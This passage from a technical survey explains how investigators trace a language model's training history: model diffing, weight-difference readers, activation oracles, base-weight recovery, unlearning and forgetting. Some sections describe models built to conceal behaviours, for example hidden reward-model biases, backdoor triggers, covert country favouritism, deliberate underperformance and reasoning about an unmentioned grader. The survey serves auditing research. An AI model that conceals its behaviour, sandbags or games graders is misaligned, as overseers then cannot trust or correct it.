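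Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions. A student with the same base model was trained on those answers and scored 59.8% on letter counting, 32.5 points above the base. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it often vanished when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. It also disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, so they concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning, so that conclusion now looks too strong. Feng, Springer and colleagues found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that restricting the weight changes strengthens the effect.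 After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to produce the effect.

Subliminal learning is therefore a poor test of distillation. An investigator would have to know of an odd trait in the teacher, and its absence from the student would be almost no evidence against distillation. Finding the trait would be most informative when the two models share a base, because the weights can reveal the base but not where the fine-tuning data came from. Subliminal learning also means that a teacher may have influenced a student even if nothing in the training set looks suspicious.

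The training data or the change in weights may be more useful than the student's answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's hidden prompt from the data, even when training on that data had barely changed the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from a student's LoRA update without the data. Neither method needs the student to reveal the trait in its answers, but the first requires the fine-tuning data and the second requires the update and the base model. A company accused of copying is unlikely to hand these over voluntarily.

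## What can be read of the fine-tuning a model received?

An investigator who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can often name the subject of the fine-tuning without seeing any of the data. This works best when the developer fine-tuned the model on a single narrow subject. The method, amount and purpose of the training are much harder to recover.

Most of the methods find what changed by comparing the model's activations, output probabilities or weights before and after fine-tuning. Researchers call this model diffing.

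### Activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much a simple subtraction can reveal. They ran 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, through both models. For the first five tokens of each text, they recorded the activations $h$ at the middle layer and averaged the difference at each position $j$:

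$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right).$$

Averaging the change in a model's activations after fine-tuning over many texts mostly cancels the differences specific to each text and leaves the shift common to all of them. For instance, after fine-tuning on documents about cakes, a model's activations shift slightly towards baking even at the start of an unrelated news story.

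The average difference is a list of numbers, so it has to be translated into words. One method, called Patchscope, uses a prompt in which a few tokens each appear twice, joined by an arrow, followed by a question mark. The researchers insert the difference at the end of this prompt, and the model's likeliest next tokens show which words it resembles. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments, the ten likeliest tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another method is to add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. When the same model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the difference added, it began describing a cosy cat coffee.

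An automated investigator, based on GPT-5, then read these results and wrote a description of the fine-tuning. In some runs it could also send prompts to both models. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

The 33 test models came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six to hint at a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

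| What the investigator had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The last row may understate what answers alone can reveal. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved a method in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs. The improved method did about as well as one based on the models' internal features.

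### Why narrow training is so easy to read

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cake-related text. To test this, they took the average shift in activations from the base model to the fine-tuned model, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the base model's. In all three models they tried, this made the fine-tuning documents harder to predict. In two of them it also made ordinary web text easier to predict, so the shift had helped with the training documents at the expense of other text. The result for the third model was unclear, because replacing other directions did similar harm.

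If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents made the trace much fainter, and with 40,000 ordinary documents the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. In one Llama model, the trace fell to the baseline with 4,000, but that model also learned the false facts less well.

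Safety researchers often test their tools on models they have narrowly trained to have a known flaw. Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistically easy to read. They found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A tool that succeeds on a model trained only on cake documents might therefore find nothing in a commercial assistant.

### Output scores and weights

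A trace of fine-tuning that is too faint to read in a model's activations may still be readable in its next-token scores. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares only the scores that the model gives each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token makes the list. This found more relevant words than the activation method at every training mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

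Researchers also applied the method to a model that another group had trained to have 52 hidden biases and then trained again to conceal them. All 52 came from false claims about reward models, which score answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The method produced words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

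The choice of text affected which words came out. Spanish text brought out words for colours, which matched a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. But Kocher and colleagues matched the words to a list of biases they already had. Without that list, an investigator who saw "chocolate" would know to look into chocolate, but not what the model had learned to do with it.

A model's weights can reveal hidden behaviour that doesn't show when the model processes ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built models with backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. One model brought up whales whenever it saw a certain string. The researchers subtracted the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's, found the main directions of change and translated them into words. The best version ranked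 a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Half of the settings used models trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, which badly weakened methods that read activations or outputs. Other alterations defeated the weight method, and no single method withstood both kinds of alteration.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows that the fine-tuning taught the model to recognise the string, but it doesn't show that the string changes the model's behaviour.

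### Descriptions in plain language

Lists of words leave the interpretation to the investigator. Some newer methods produce sentences instead.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe changes in its own weights. They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a base model, each with a different hidden topic that it brought up only after a secret code. One copy worked basketball into its answers if the message began with the right digits. They then trained one small LoRA adapter on 4,660 of the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy had to name its topic when asked what it was trained on.

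The adapter's answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 on the 100 copies kept for testing, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on each copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions. A second adapter identified a news headline from models trained on 100 stories that were based on the headline but didn't contain it. But an adapter trained for one of these tasks was almost useless for the other.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles only on activations from models before fine-tuning, then applied them to fine-tuned copies. On 20 models that hinted at a secret word without stating it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals. Ordinary chat made up 90% of these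 models' fine-tuning data, so extremely narrow training doesn't explain the result.

In 2026 researchers began using natural language autoencoders, which need no labelled examples. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct it from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors commonly use these autoencoders before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the autoencoders revealed cases in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

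Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used these autoencoders to describe activation differences. On three models trained to give bad advice, investigators using the descriptions received an average grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 for the method of Minder and colleagues, 3.18 for activation oracles and 1.80 for ordinary conversation. The descriptions focused on genre and format, and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing.

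In the models with secret words, the clearest signal came from the fixed text before the user's message, so an investigator could find the word without asking the model anything. But "book" appeared in the descriptions for every model, so its appearance for the model whose secret word was "book" is weak evidence that the method worked. The autoencoders worked without retraining on lightly fine-tuned copies, but not on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. In a separate test, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the secret word appeared in descriptions of lightly fine-tuned copies at 14% to 27% of positions.

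A fluent description may be wrong, or may come from the wrong source. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text alone. This is less of a problem for the secret words, because they don't appear in the prompts. A description can also identify an activation without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple classifiers were better at identifying what the same activations represented.

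### Models trained not to confess

*AuditBench* (2026) trained 56 models to have a worrying behaviour, such as covertly favouring one country's interests. It also trained them to deny the behaviour, because the test would be too easy if they admitted it when asked.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of Goel and colleagues to a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, with ten guesses allowed per attempt. The best earlier tool for reading a model's internals reached 44%, and another method that used only the model's answers reached 53%. Internal methods no longer had the large advantage they had shown on narrowly trained models, which supports the warning that such models are too easy a test.

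The adapter also produces many false alarms, because it tends to invent a behaviour when a model has none of those the adapter learned to report. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, only about twice the 15.8% rate for similar models without this behaviour. A successor, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), studies changes that nobody implanted deliberately.

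### Subject, method, amount and purpose

In most of these tests, an investigator can score well mainly by naming the subject of the fine-tuning, which is the easiest part to identify. Even in the favourable tests by Minder and colleagues, the investigator found the details far less often than the broad subject.

Fine-tuning sometimes leaves accidental clues to the training method. Kocher and colleagues sorted the words from one model into groups, and one group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters. These came from headings in the made-up documents used to train the model, so they hinted at the kind of training data. In other cases the method stays hidden. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in cipher. For seven of the models, the adapter's output indicated at least once that the model no longer refused harmful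 requests. The output never mentioned a cipher for any of the nine.

The strength of a trace is a poor guide to the amount of training. Minder and colleagues found that either using fewer fine-tuning documents or adding ordinary text could weaken the trace, so a faint trace could mean a short narrow run or a longer mixed one, which is another case of equifinality. The order of fine-tuning stages leaves a separate trace in the activations.

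The purpose of fine-tuning is even harder to identify. The model with 52 hidden biases revealed 16 of them with the adapter and only 2 without it, but its answers never included the aim that connected them, which was to get high scores from reward models. *AuditBench* reports that three of four human teams discovered that aim in the original version of this test.

### Recovering a hidden base model

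All the comparisons between two models require the base model, which a developer may not have published. If several fine-tuned versions are public, an investigator can sometimes reconstruct the base model from them. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed how to do this for models fine-tuned with LoRA.

LoRA makes only a low-rank change to each weight matrix. In the simplest case, rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. If the change is a two-by-two matrix, the product of its diagonal entries therefore equals the product of the other two.

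Suppose three models come from the same hidden base, each with a rank-1 change:

$$W'_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&7\end{pmatrix},\quad W'_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\quad W'_3=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the investigator already knows that the base has zeros off the diagonal, and needs only its diagonal entries, $p$ and $q$. Subtracting the base from each model must leave a rank-1 change, so

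$$(3-p)(7-q)=4,\quad (4-p)(5-q)=4,\quad (3-p)(6-q)=3.$$

Infinitely many pairs satisfy the first equation, but only $p=2$, $q=3$ and $p=5$, $q=9$ also satisfy the second. The third equation rules out $p=5$, $q=9$, so the base's diagonal entries are 2 and 3. Averaging the three models would have given about 3.3 and 6, because the changes don't cancel out.

The same principle applies to real matrices, which are far larger and whose changes usually have a higher rank $r$, meaning that every row is a combination of the same $r$ rows. Each model has weights $W'_i = W + M_i$, where $W$ is the shared base and $M_i$ is a change of rank $r$ or less. The algorithm starts with the average of the models as its guess for $W$. It subtracts this guess from each model and keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns in the remainder as its estimate of $M_i$. It then subtracts each estimate from its model, averages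 the results to get the next guess for $W$, and repeats these steps until the guesses settle.

Five fine-tuned versions were enough to recover Stable Diffusion, an image generator, almost exactly. On a measure of how different two images look, the recovered model's images were 0.009 from the original's, compared with 0.482 for a simple average of the five versions. For the language model Mistral-7B, the researchers used 12 versions after supervised fine-tuning and 8 after DPO. They present the method as a security warning because a developer might release only safety-trained versions and assume that nobody could undo the training.

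Subtracting one fine-tuned version's weights from another's also shows whether both came from the same base model. If they did, the base cancels out, and the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the ranks of the two fine-tuning changes. If the bases differ, the difference has full rank. Horwitz and colleagues used this to spot a model made from Stable Diffusion 1.4 among others made from version 1.5.

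### When the base model stays hidden

The method doesn't work if fine-tuning adjusted all the weights freely, since the changes then need not have low rank. It also fails if only one version is public. The investigator may then have to use a relative of the base model. Minder and colleagues tried this with chat models that had later learned false facts. They subtracted the model from before chat training instead of the chat model, and the investigator did about as well. But the false facts came from a strong, narrow final stage of training. The effects of a weaker stage might be hard to distinguish from the other changes between the two models.

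An investigator with no related model for comparison can still examine the finished model's activations. The oracle that named secret words 21% of the time used only the fine-tuned model's activations, not their difference from another model's, although the oracle's training had relied on the model from before fine-tuning. Without a comparison, the investigator mainly loses the ability to tell what fine-tuning added from what was already there.

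An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that an adapter is less likely to report a concealed behaviour if the model already had it when the adapter's training began. When they used two models with concealed behaviours as starting points for training, the adapter reported the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was introduced afterwards. When they applied adapters to an original model instead of a fine-tuned copy, many of the other behaviours the adapters reported were invented.

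## What does later training erase, and what survives it?

Later training often erases less than the change in a model's answers suggests. It overwrites what interferes with the new task and tends to leave the rest unchanged, so a model can stop showing any sign of a skill and still keep traces of it in its weights. Training a new, randomly initialized network on the old one's outputs removes much more.

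### Overwriting, neglect and slow decay

A model with only two weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose it predicts $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the first stage of training sets the weights to (3, 2). In the second stage, $x_2$ is zero in every example, and the data fit best when $w_1$ is 5. Each update changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_1 = \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_1, \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_2,$$

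where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y$ is the correct answer. Since $x_2$ is always zero, the second weight never moves, and the model ends at (5, 2).

The second stage has overwritten the 3. A model that began this stage at (8, 2) would also have ended at (5, 2), so nobody could tell the two histories apart. The 2 survives because nothing in the second stage acts to change it. Testing the model on second-stage data would never reveal the 2, but a single input with $x_2 = 1$ would.

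Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, a common training algorithm, the shrinkage per step is the learning rate times a decay setting. A learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a setting of 0.1 give 0.003%. After 100,000 steps, a neglected weight keeps

$$(1-0.00003)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 5\%$$

of its value, so the 2 falls to about 0.1. The first weight stays near 5 because the data keep pulling it back. Decay does much less during fine-tuning, which uses lower learning rates and fewer steps. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, 10,000 steps would remove only 0.1%.

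In a real model, most weights take part in many predictions, so overwriting and neglect are matters of degree. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured them for passages that Pythia models had memorized. If $u$ is the amount that an update subtracts from the weights, and $\Phi$ is the direction in which the loss on a passage rises fastest, the update changes that loss by

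$$-\lVert \Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A positive cosine strengthens the memory, a negative one damages it, and a cosine near zero leaves it alone.

For memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, the cosine with updates from other text was negative through most of training. Training on other text kept overwriting these passages, and repetition restored them. For memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer, the cosine stayed close to zero, so they seem to have survived because updates from other text had little effect on them. These are averages over 32 passages of each kind, based on simulated updates at saved checkpoints.

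If repetition is what preserves the first kind, they should fade once it stops. *Hubble* found this even for passages inserted 256 times.

The order of fine-tuning stages also stays partly readable. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on data from all the stages mixed together, the trace of that order weakened mostly in the first few epochs and then barely changed. They suggest that training puts no pressure on the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with its task.

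### How fast early influence must fade

Researchers can prove that early data lose their influence on a model, but only under conditions that real networks often break. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, consider two training runs whose weights are a distance $a$ apart because of one early record. Every later step adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no step pushes the runs further apart. After $T$ steps,

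$$D_\alpha \le \frac{\alpha\,a^2}{2T\sigma^2}.$$

Here $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily someone who sees only the final weights could tell the runs apart, and $\alpha$ is an adjustable parameter. In the worst case, the gap stays at $a$ while the accumulated noise grows to $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. If $a$ equals $\sigma$, the best possible guess about which run produced the model is right 69% of the time after one step and 52% after 100 steps.

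This bound shrinks only as $1/T$. If a model processes $n$ records one at a time, the first record's privacy loss is $1/n$ of the last one's. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) showed that influence fades much faster, at a geometric rate, if every step brings the runs strictly closer together. If each step cuts the gap by 10%, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) extends the basic argument to steps that are themselves random, as when training draws its examples at random.

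The geometric result requires a loss shaped like a single bowl, but a large network's loss has many valleys. For example, the loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$ for a single weight $w$ is lowest at −1 and 1. Two runs that start at −0.01 and 0.01 move into different valleys, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 2. Further training won't close the gap without enough noise to move a run from one valley to the other.

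*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) builds a case like this with k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of clusters. The data had three natural clusters, but k-means had to produce two, so it merged the middle cluster with a neighbour. A single outlier determined which neighbour, and adding more data didn't reverse the choice. A test of whether the outlier had been in the data was right 97% of the time.

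The proofs also rely on noise, which ordinary training doesn't deliberately add. The random choice of training examples can serve the same purpose, and Jagielski and colleagues proved that it does in the simple task of estimating an average. But this randomness doesn't hide an example from someone who knows the order of the data, so how much a model seems to have forgotten depends partly on what the investigator knows. The same researchers used the full dataset and batch order of a small image classifier to simulate its training with and without a given example. Dozens of epochs after the example's only appearance, they could still tell with 97% accuracy whether the classifier had seen it.

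### A limit on detecting single records

Differential privacy limits what any test can detect, even if the investigator knows all the other data. A training method satisfies it, with settings $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if including one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its value without the record, plus $\delta$, and the same holds for leaving the record out. A positive result on a membership test is one such outcome, so

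$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a false positive rate of 1%, no test can detect more than about 2.7% of training records. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the same formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit.

The formula also gives a minimum value of $\varepsilon$ for a given test result. When it used the original OLMo 2 run as a reference, the main test by Banaei and colleagues detected 3.8% of the documents that their own model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. If $\delta$ is zero and we ignore sampling error, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 3.8 \approx 1.3$.

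The differential privacy guarantee weakens for groups of records. With $\delta = 0$, the $\varepsilon$ for ten copies of a text is ten times the $\varepsilon$ for one. A setting that protects one article may do little for a newspaper's archive, and it isn't meant to hide a fine-tuning topic or an ancestor model. Even without repetition, evidence builds up quickly across documents. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 13 matched pairs of seen and unseen documents gave a test 80% power at the 5% significance level.

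### How models forget single texts

To measure forgetting, researchers can train two models that differ only in a few added examples, stop using those examples, and check at intervals whether a test can still tell the models apart. Jagielski and colleagues did this in 2022. For speech and language models, the added examples were canaries, the random strings that developers also plant as marks. They scored each canary by its exposure,

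$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible canaries}}{\text{rank of the real one}},$$

where the model's loss determines the rank. If the model knows nothing about the canary, it typically ranks about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of 1.

In a speech recognition model, canaries repeated 20 times reached an exposure of 14, meaning they ranked in about the top 1 in 16,000. After 10,000 steps without them, exposure was 5.6, or about 1 in 50, and after another 40,000 steps it was roughly 2. A language model with 110 million weights was trained on its canaries in a single batch. Their exposure reached only 2 and fell to the level of guessing within 10,000 steps.

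Repeating an example slowed forgetting, and so did lowering the learning rate soon after the example appeared. An image classifier remembered examples added just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate for longer than examples added just after it, because the updates after the cut were ten times smaller than the update that had stored the earlier examples.

Post-training probably erases so little partly because its updates are small. Banaei and colleagues ran their OLMo 2 model and its reference model through the full official post-training recipe, which includes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. On average, the inserted documents kept 89% of their effect on the model's likelihoods. Mid-training had erased far more of the effect of documents inserted early in that stage. The model has only 1 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

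A model can also keep long memorized passages through further pretraining. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared Comma, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, with DFM Decoder, which was made by training Comma on another 30 billion. Given the openings of Comma's training documents, Comma reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text in 13.6% of its outputs, and DFM Decoder did so in 11.4%. Adding an English cue word to the prompt widened the gap to 10.9% against 6.5%, so the amount of forgetting depends on the prompt. A third of the new data came from the same collection as the old, which probably helped preserve the passages.

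Models can also recover forgotten text during later training. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), some email addresses that models had stopped reproducing became extractable again when later training text shared short token sequences with them.

### Relearning as evidence

A model that has lost a skill may relearn it faster than a model that never had it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this with speech recognition models, to simulate children adopted into a country with a different language. They trained one set of models on German for 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to French, replacing the tokenizer but keeping the weights.

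After 4,000 updates on French, the models' predictions showed no remaining knowledge of German. They predicted German tokens with 25.9% accuracy, about the same as when they received unrelated audio (25.4%). They eventually reached 93.6% on French, compared with 93.7% for models that had learned only French.

The lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, still organised German speech slightly more like a German model's lowest layers than those of a French-only model did. This similarity levelled off instead of fading, even though the learning rate never fell. But models that had started with English were nearly as similar to the German model, so the similarity alone was not enough to identify German as the first language.

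The evidence from relearning was clearer. The German-first models reached 70% accuracy on German in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models and 12.8% fewer than English-first models. Swapping the lowest layers with those of a French-only model removed more of this advantage than swapping any other layers. However, an investigator could measure such a small difference only with several control models whose language history was known.

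Other skills show a much larger difference. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without ever rewarding them for correct replies to check. They compared these with models that had learned to reply to check and then lost the skill, either because the researchers stopped training it or because they used unlearning, which is further training meant to remove something specific. Starting from the same score, the models that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as the others needed to relearn it.

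Some of the unlearned models relearned how to escape check with almost no teaching. Ordinary training resumed, still without any reward for replies to check, and we can compare the probability the models gave to legal escapes with the probability they gave to moves that left the king in danger. In one group, the share on legal escapes rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps. In models that had never been taught to escape check, it changed by less than 0.03.

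The advantage of having once had a skill depends on the skill and on how thoroughly it was removed. For one rule in written chemical formulas, never-taught models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens as models that had once had the skill. For matching verbs to their subjects in web text, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, so in some comparisons there was no advantage. Removal of the verb-matching skill had not brought models down to the never-taught level.

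The choice of control matters even more. Chess models that had never been taught the skill also learned it quickly once their general training was far enough along. They needed less than 1% of the tokens that a model starting from random weights needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting the warm-up steps. They were slower to learn an artificial rule of equal difficulty, so they had apparently picked up much of the real skill from the rest of the game. Similarly, a language model with 7 billion weights was trained with 97% of the documents on the programming language Rust removed. It then closed half of its accuracy gap on Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that a normally trained model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

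To test whether a model once had a skill, its learning speed should be compared with that of an equally advanced model that was never taught the skill. If the tested model learns the skill in 0.5 million tokens, the equally advanced model in 5 million, and an untrained model in a billion, the relevant ratio is 10. The ratio of 2,000 between the untrained model and the tested one mostly reflects general ability.

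### Does deliberate removal leave its own trace?

Developers use unlearning to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge, but it often only suppresses the material. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that models can appear to have forgotten something even though minimal fine-tuning restores their original behaviour. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, retrained models regained much of their lost accuracy but remained less accurate than the original model, and the gap was larger when the researchers had unlearned 30–50% of the knowledge.

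Unlearning can also leave detectable traces. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of original models from those of unlearned models. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the removed material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

Of the two unlearning methods studied, one scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject, and the other trains the model against unwanted answers. Activations just before the output gave a clearer signal of unlearning than text did, and in some cases the shift in activations was visible in an earlier layer but not in the last one. A classifier trained on one model also worked well on others, so an investigator may not need an unlearned copy of the exact model.

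Comparing original and unlearned models can't by itself show that unlearning caused the difference, since other kinds of fine-tuning also change a model's outputs. An investigator would want control models that had received the same amount of training for some other purpose.

Tests can sometimes identify what a developer tried to remove from a model. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested 258 models and four unlearning methods, and picked out the unlearned examples with an accuracy that reached 99% in the best case. Removing a text can therefore make its presence in the training data easier to infer than before, because membership tests on ordinary pretraining text do little better than chance.

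### What distillation leaves behind

A model can be trained to imitate one that never learned something and still retain that knowledge in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages nearly matched the English-only model's. When they trained both models on Korean text, the originally bilingual one learned much faster.

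They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The second and third models were trained to match the same outputs, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean must come from their starting weights. An equivalent experiment with multiplication and division in place of Korean gave the same result.

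In the two-weight model, for example, a student that starts at (−1, 0.4) and learns from the finished model's answers to second-stage inputs ends at (5, 0.4). The finished model's second weight, 2, doesn't affect any of those answers, so the student can't learn it from them.

Developers seldom have a model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used models that had undergone unlearning as teachers. The fresh students still relearned the material much more slowly than their teachers did. The benefit was smaller when the teacher's unlearning was incomplete. A teacher that still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems produced a student that relearned them more easily than the student of a teacher that solved only 1.3%. Partly randomising the old weights before distillation gave intermediate results, which suggests that the hidden skill depends on how much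 of the original network remains. The language models had only 100 million weights, so it is uncertain how well the finding applies to the largest models.

A model with "distilled" in its name may still have started from another model's weights. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, started from Qwen or Llama weights and still carry evidence of that descent. This may explain why He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, found that a weight-based fingerprint stayed stable under changes related to distillation, as well as under instruction tuning, quantisation and pruning. The fingerprint uses singular values, which measure the strength of the main patterns in a weight matrix and don't change when its rows or columns are reordered.

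### Which traces last longest

The ranking below orders traces in models roughly from least to most persistent, much as Yaalon classified soil properties by how quickly they adjust. It is a judgement, because the experiments used different models, amounts of training and measures of success. For instance, training order has survived more tokens of later training than unit alignment has, but it was barely detectable by then, while unit alignment was still overwhelming evidence linking Llemma to Llama 2.

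Later training erases surface style first because new text can replace it quickly, as happened when Jang and colleagues gave their student models a second teacher. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning often destroyed watermarks in a model's text. But R1's style survived later training that used none of R1's outputs, so the content of the later data can matter more than the amount.

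| Trace | Later training tested | What remained | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface style | 200 responses from a second teacher | Test named the new teacher in all 36 runs | Effect of a measured amount of unrelated training |
| Single memorized texts | Rest of a 50-billion-token mid-training stage; separately, full post-training | At most 21% of the peak effect for early texts; 89% of the average effect after post-training | Texts seen once in models with more than 1 billion weights |
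| Fine-tuning topic | A further stage meant to conceal 52 biases | Words related to at least a third of the biases | How much ordinary training hides a topic; most tests mixed in other text during fine-tuning, not afterwards |
| Training order | 30 mixed epochs for groups of facts; 2.3 trillion tokens of further pretraining for a known data order | 63% probe accuracy, against 50% for guessing; p-value below 10⁻⁴ | Distillation into a fresh network |
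| Unit alignment | 750 billion tokens of code and mathematics | Match at the limit of computer arithmetic | How much ordinary training would remove it; reordering the units defeats the basic test at once |
| Tokenizer | Any amount, if the developer keeps the tokenizer | The complete merge list | Whether the weights keep a trace of a tokenizer that the developer has replaced |

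## When does a match mislead?

Even a trace that survives later training can lead an investigator to the wrong model. In a search through thousands of models, some will match by coincidence. A match can also be genuine but have a different cause than the investigator suspects. Sometimes a person has deliberately created the match.

### Coincidence in a large search

Suppose an investigator compares a model with 10,000 possible parents, one of which is the real one. The test always detects the real parent, but it also wrongly reports a link for one in a thousand unrelated models. It will flag the real parent and about ten unrelated models, so only about one match in eleven is correct.

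With $N$ candidates, a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of matches that are right is roughly

$$\frac{d}{d+(N-1)f}.$$

The table shows how a stricter threshold or a shorter list changes this share. A stricter threshold usually misses more true parents, so the table's made-up detection rates fall as the threshold rises.

| Candidates | False positive rate | Detection rate | Innocent matches expected | Matches that are right |
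|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.009 | 99% |

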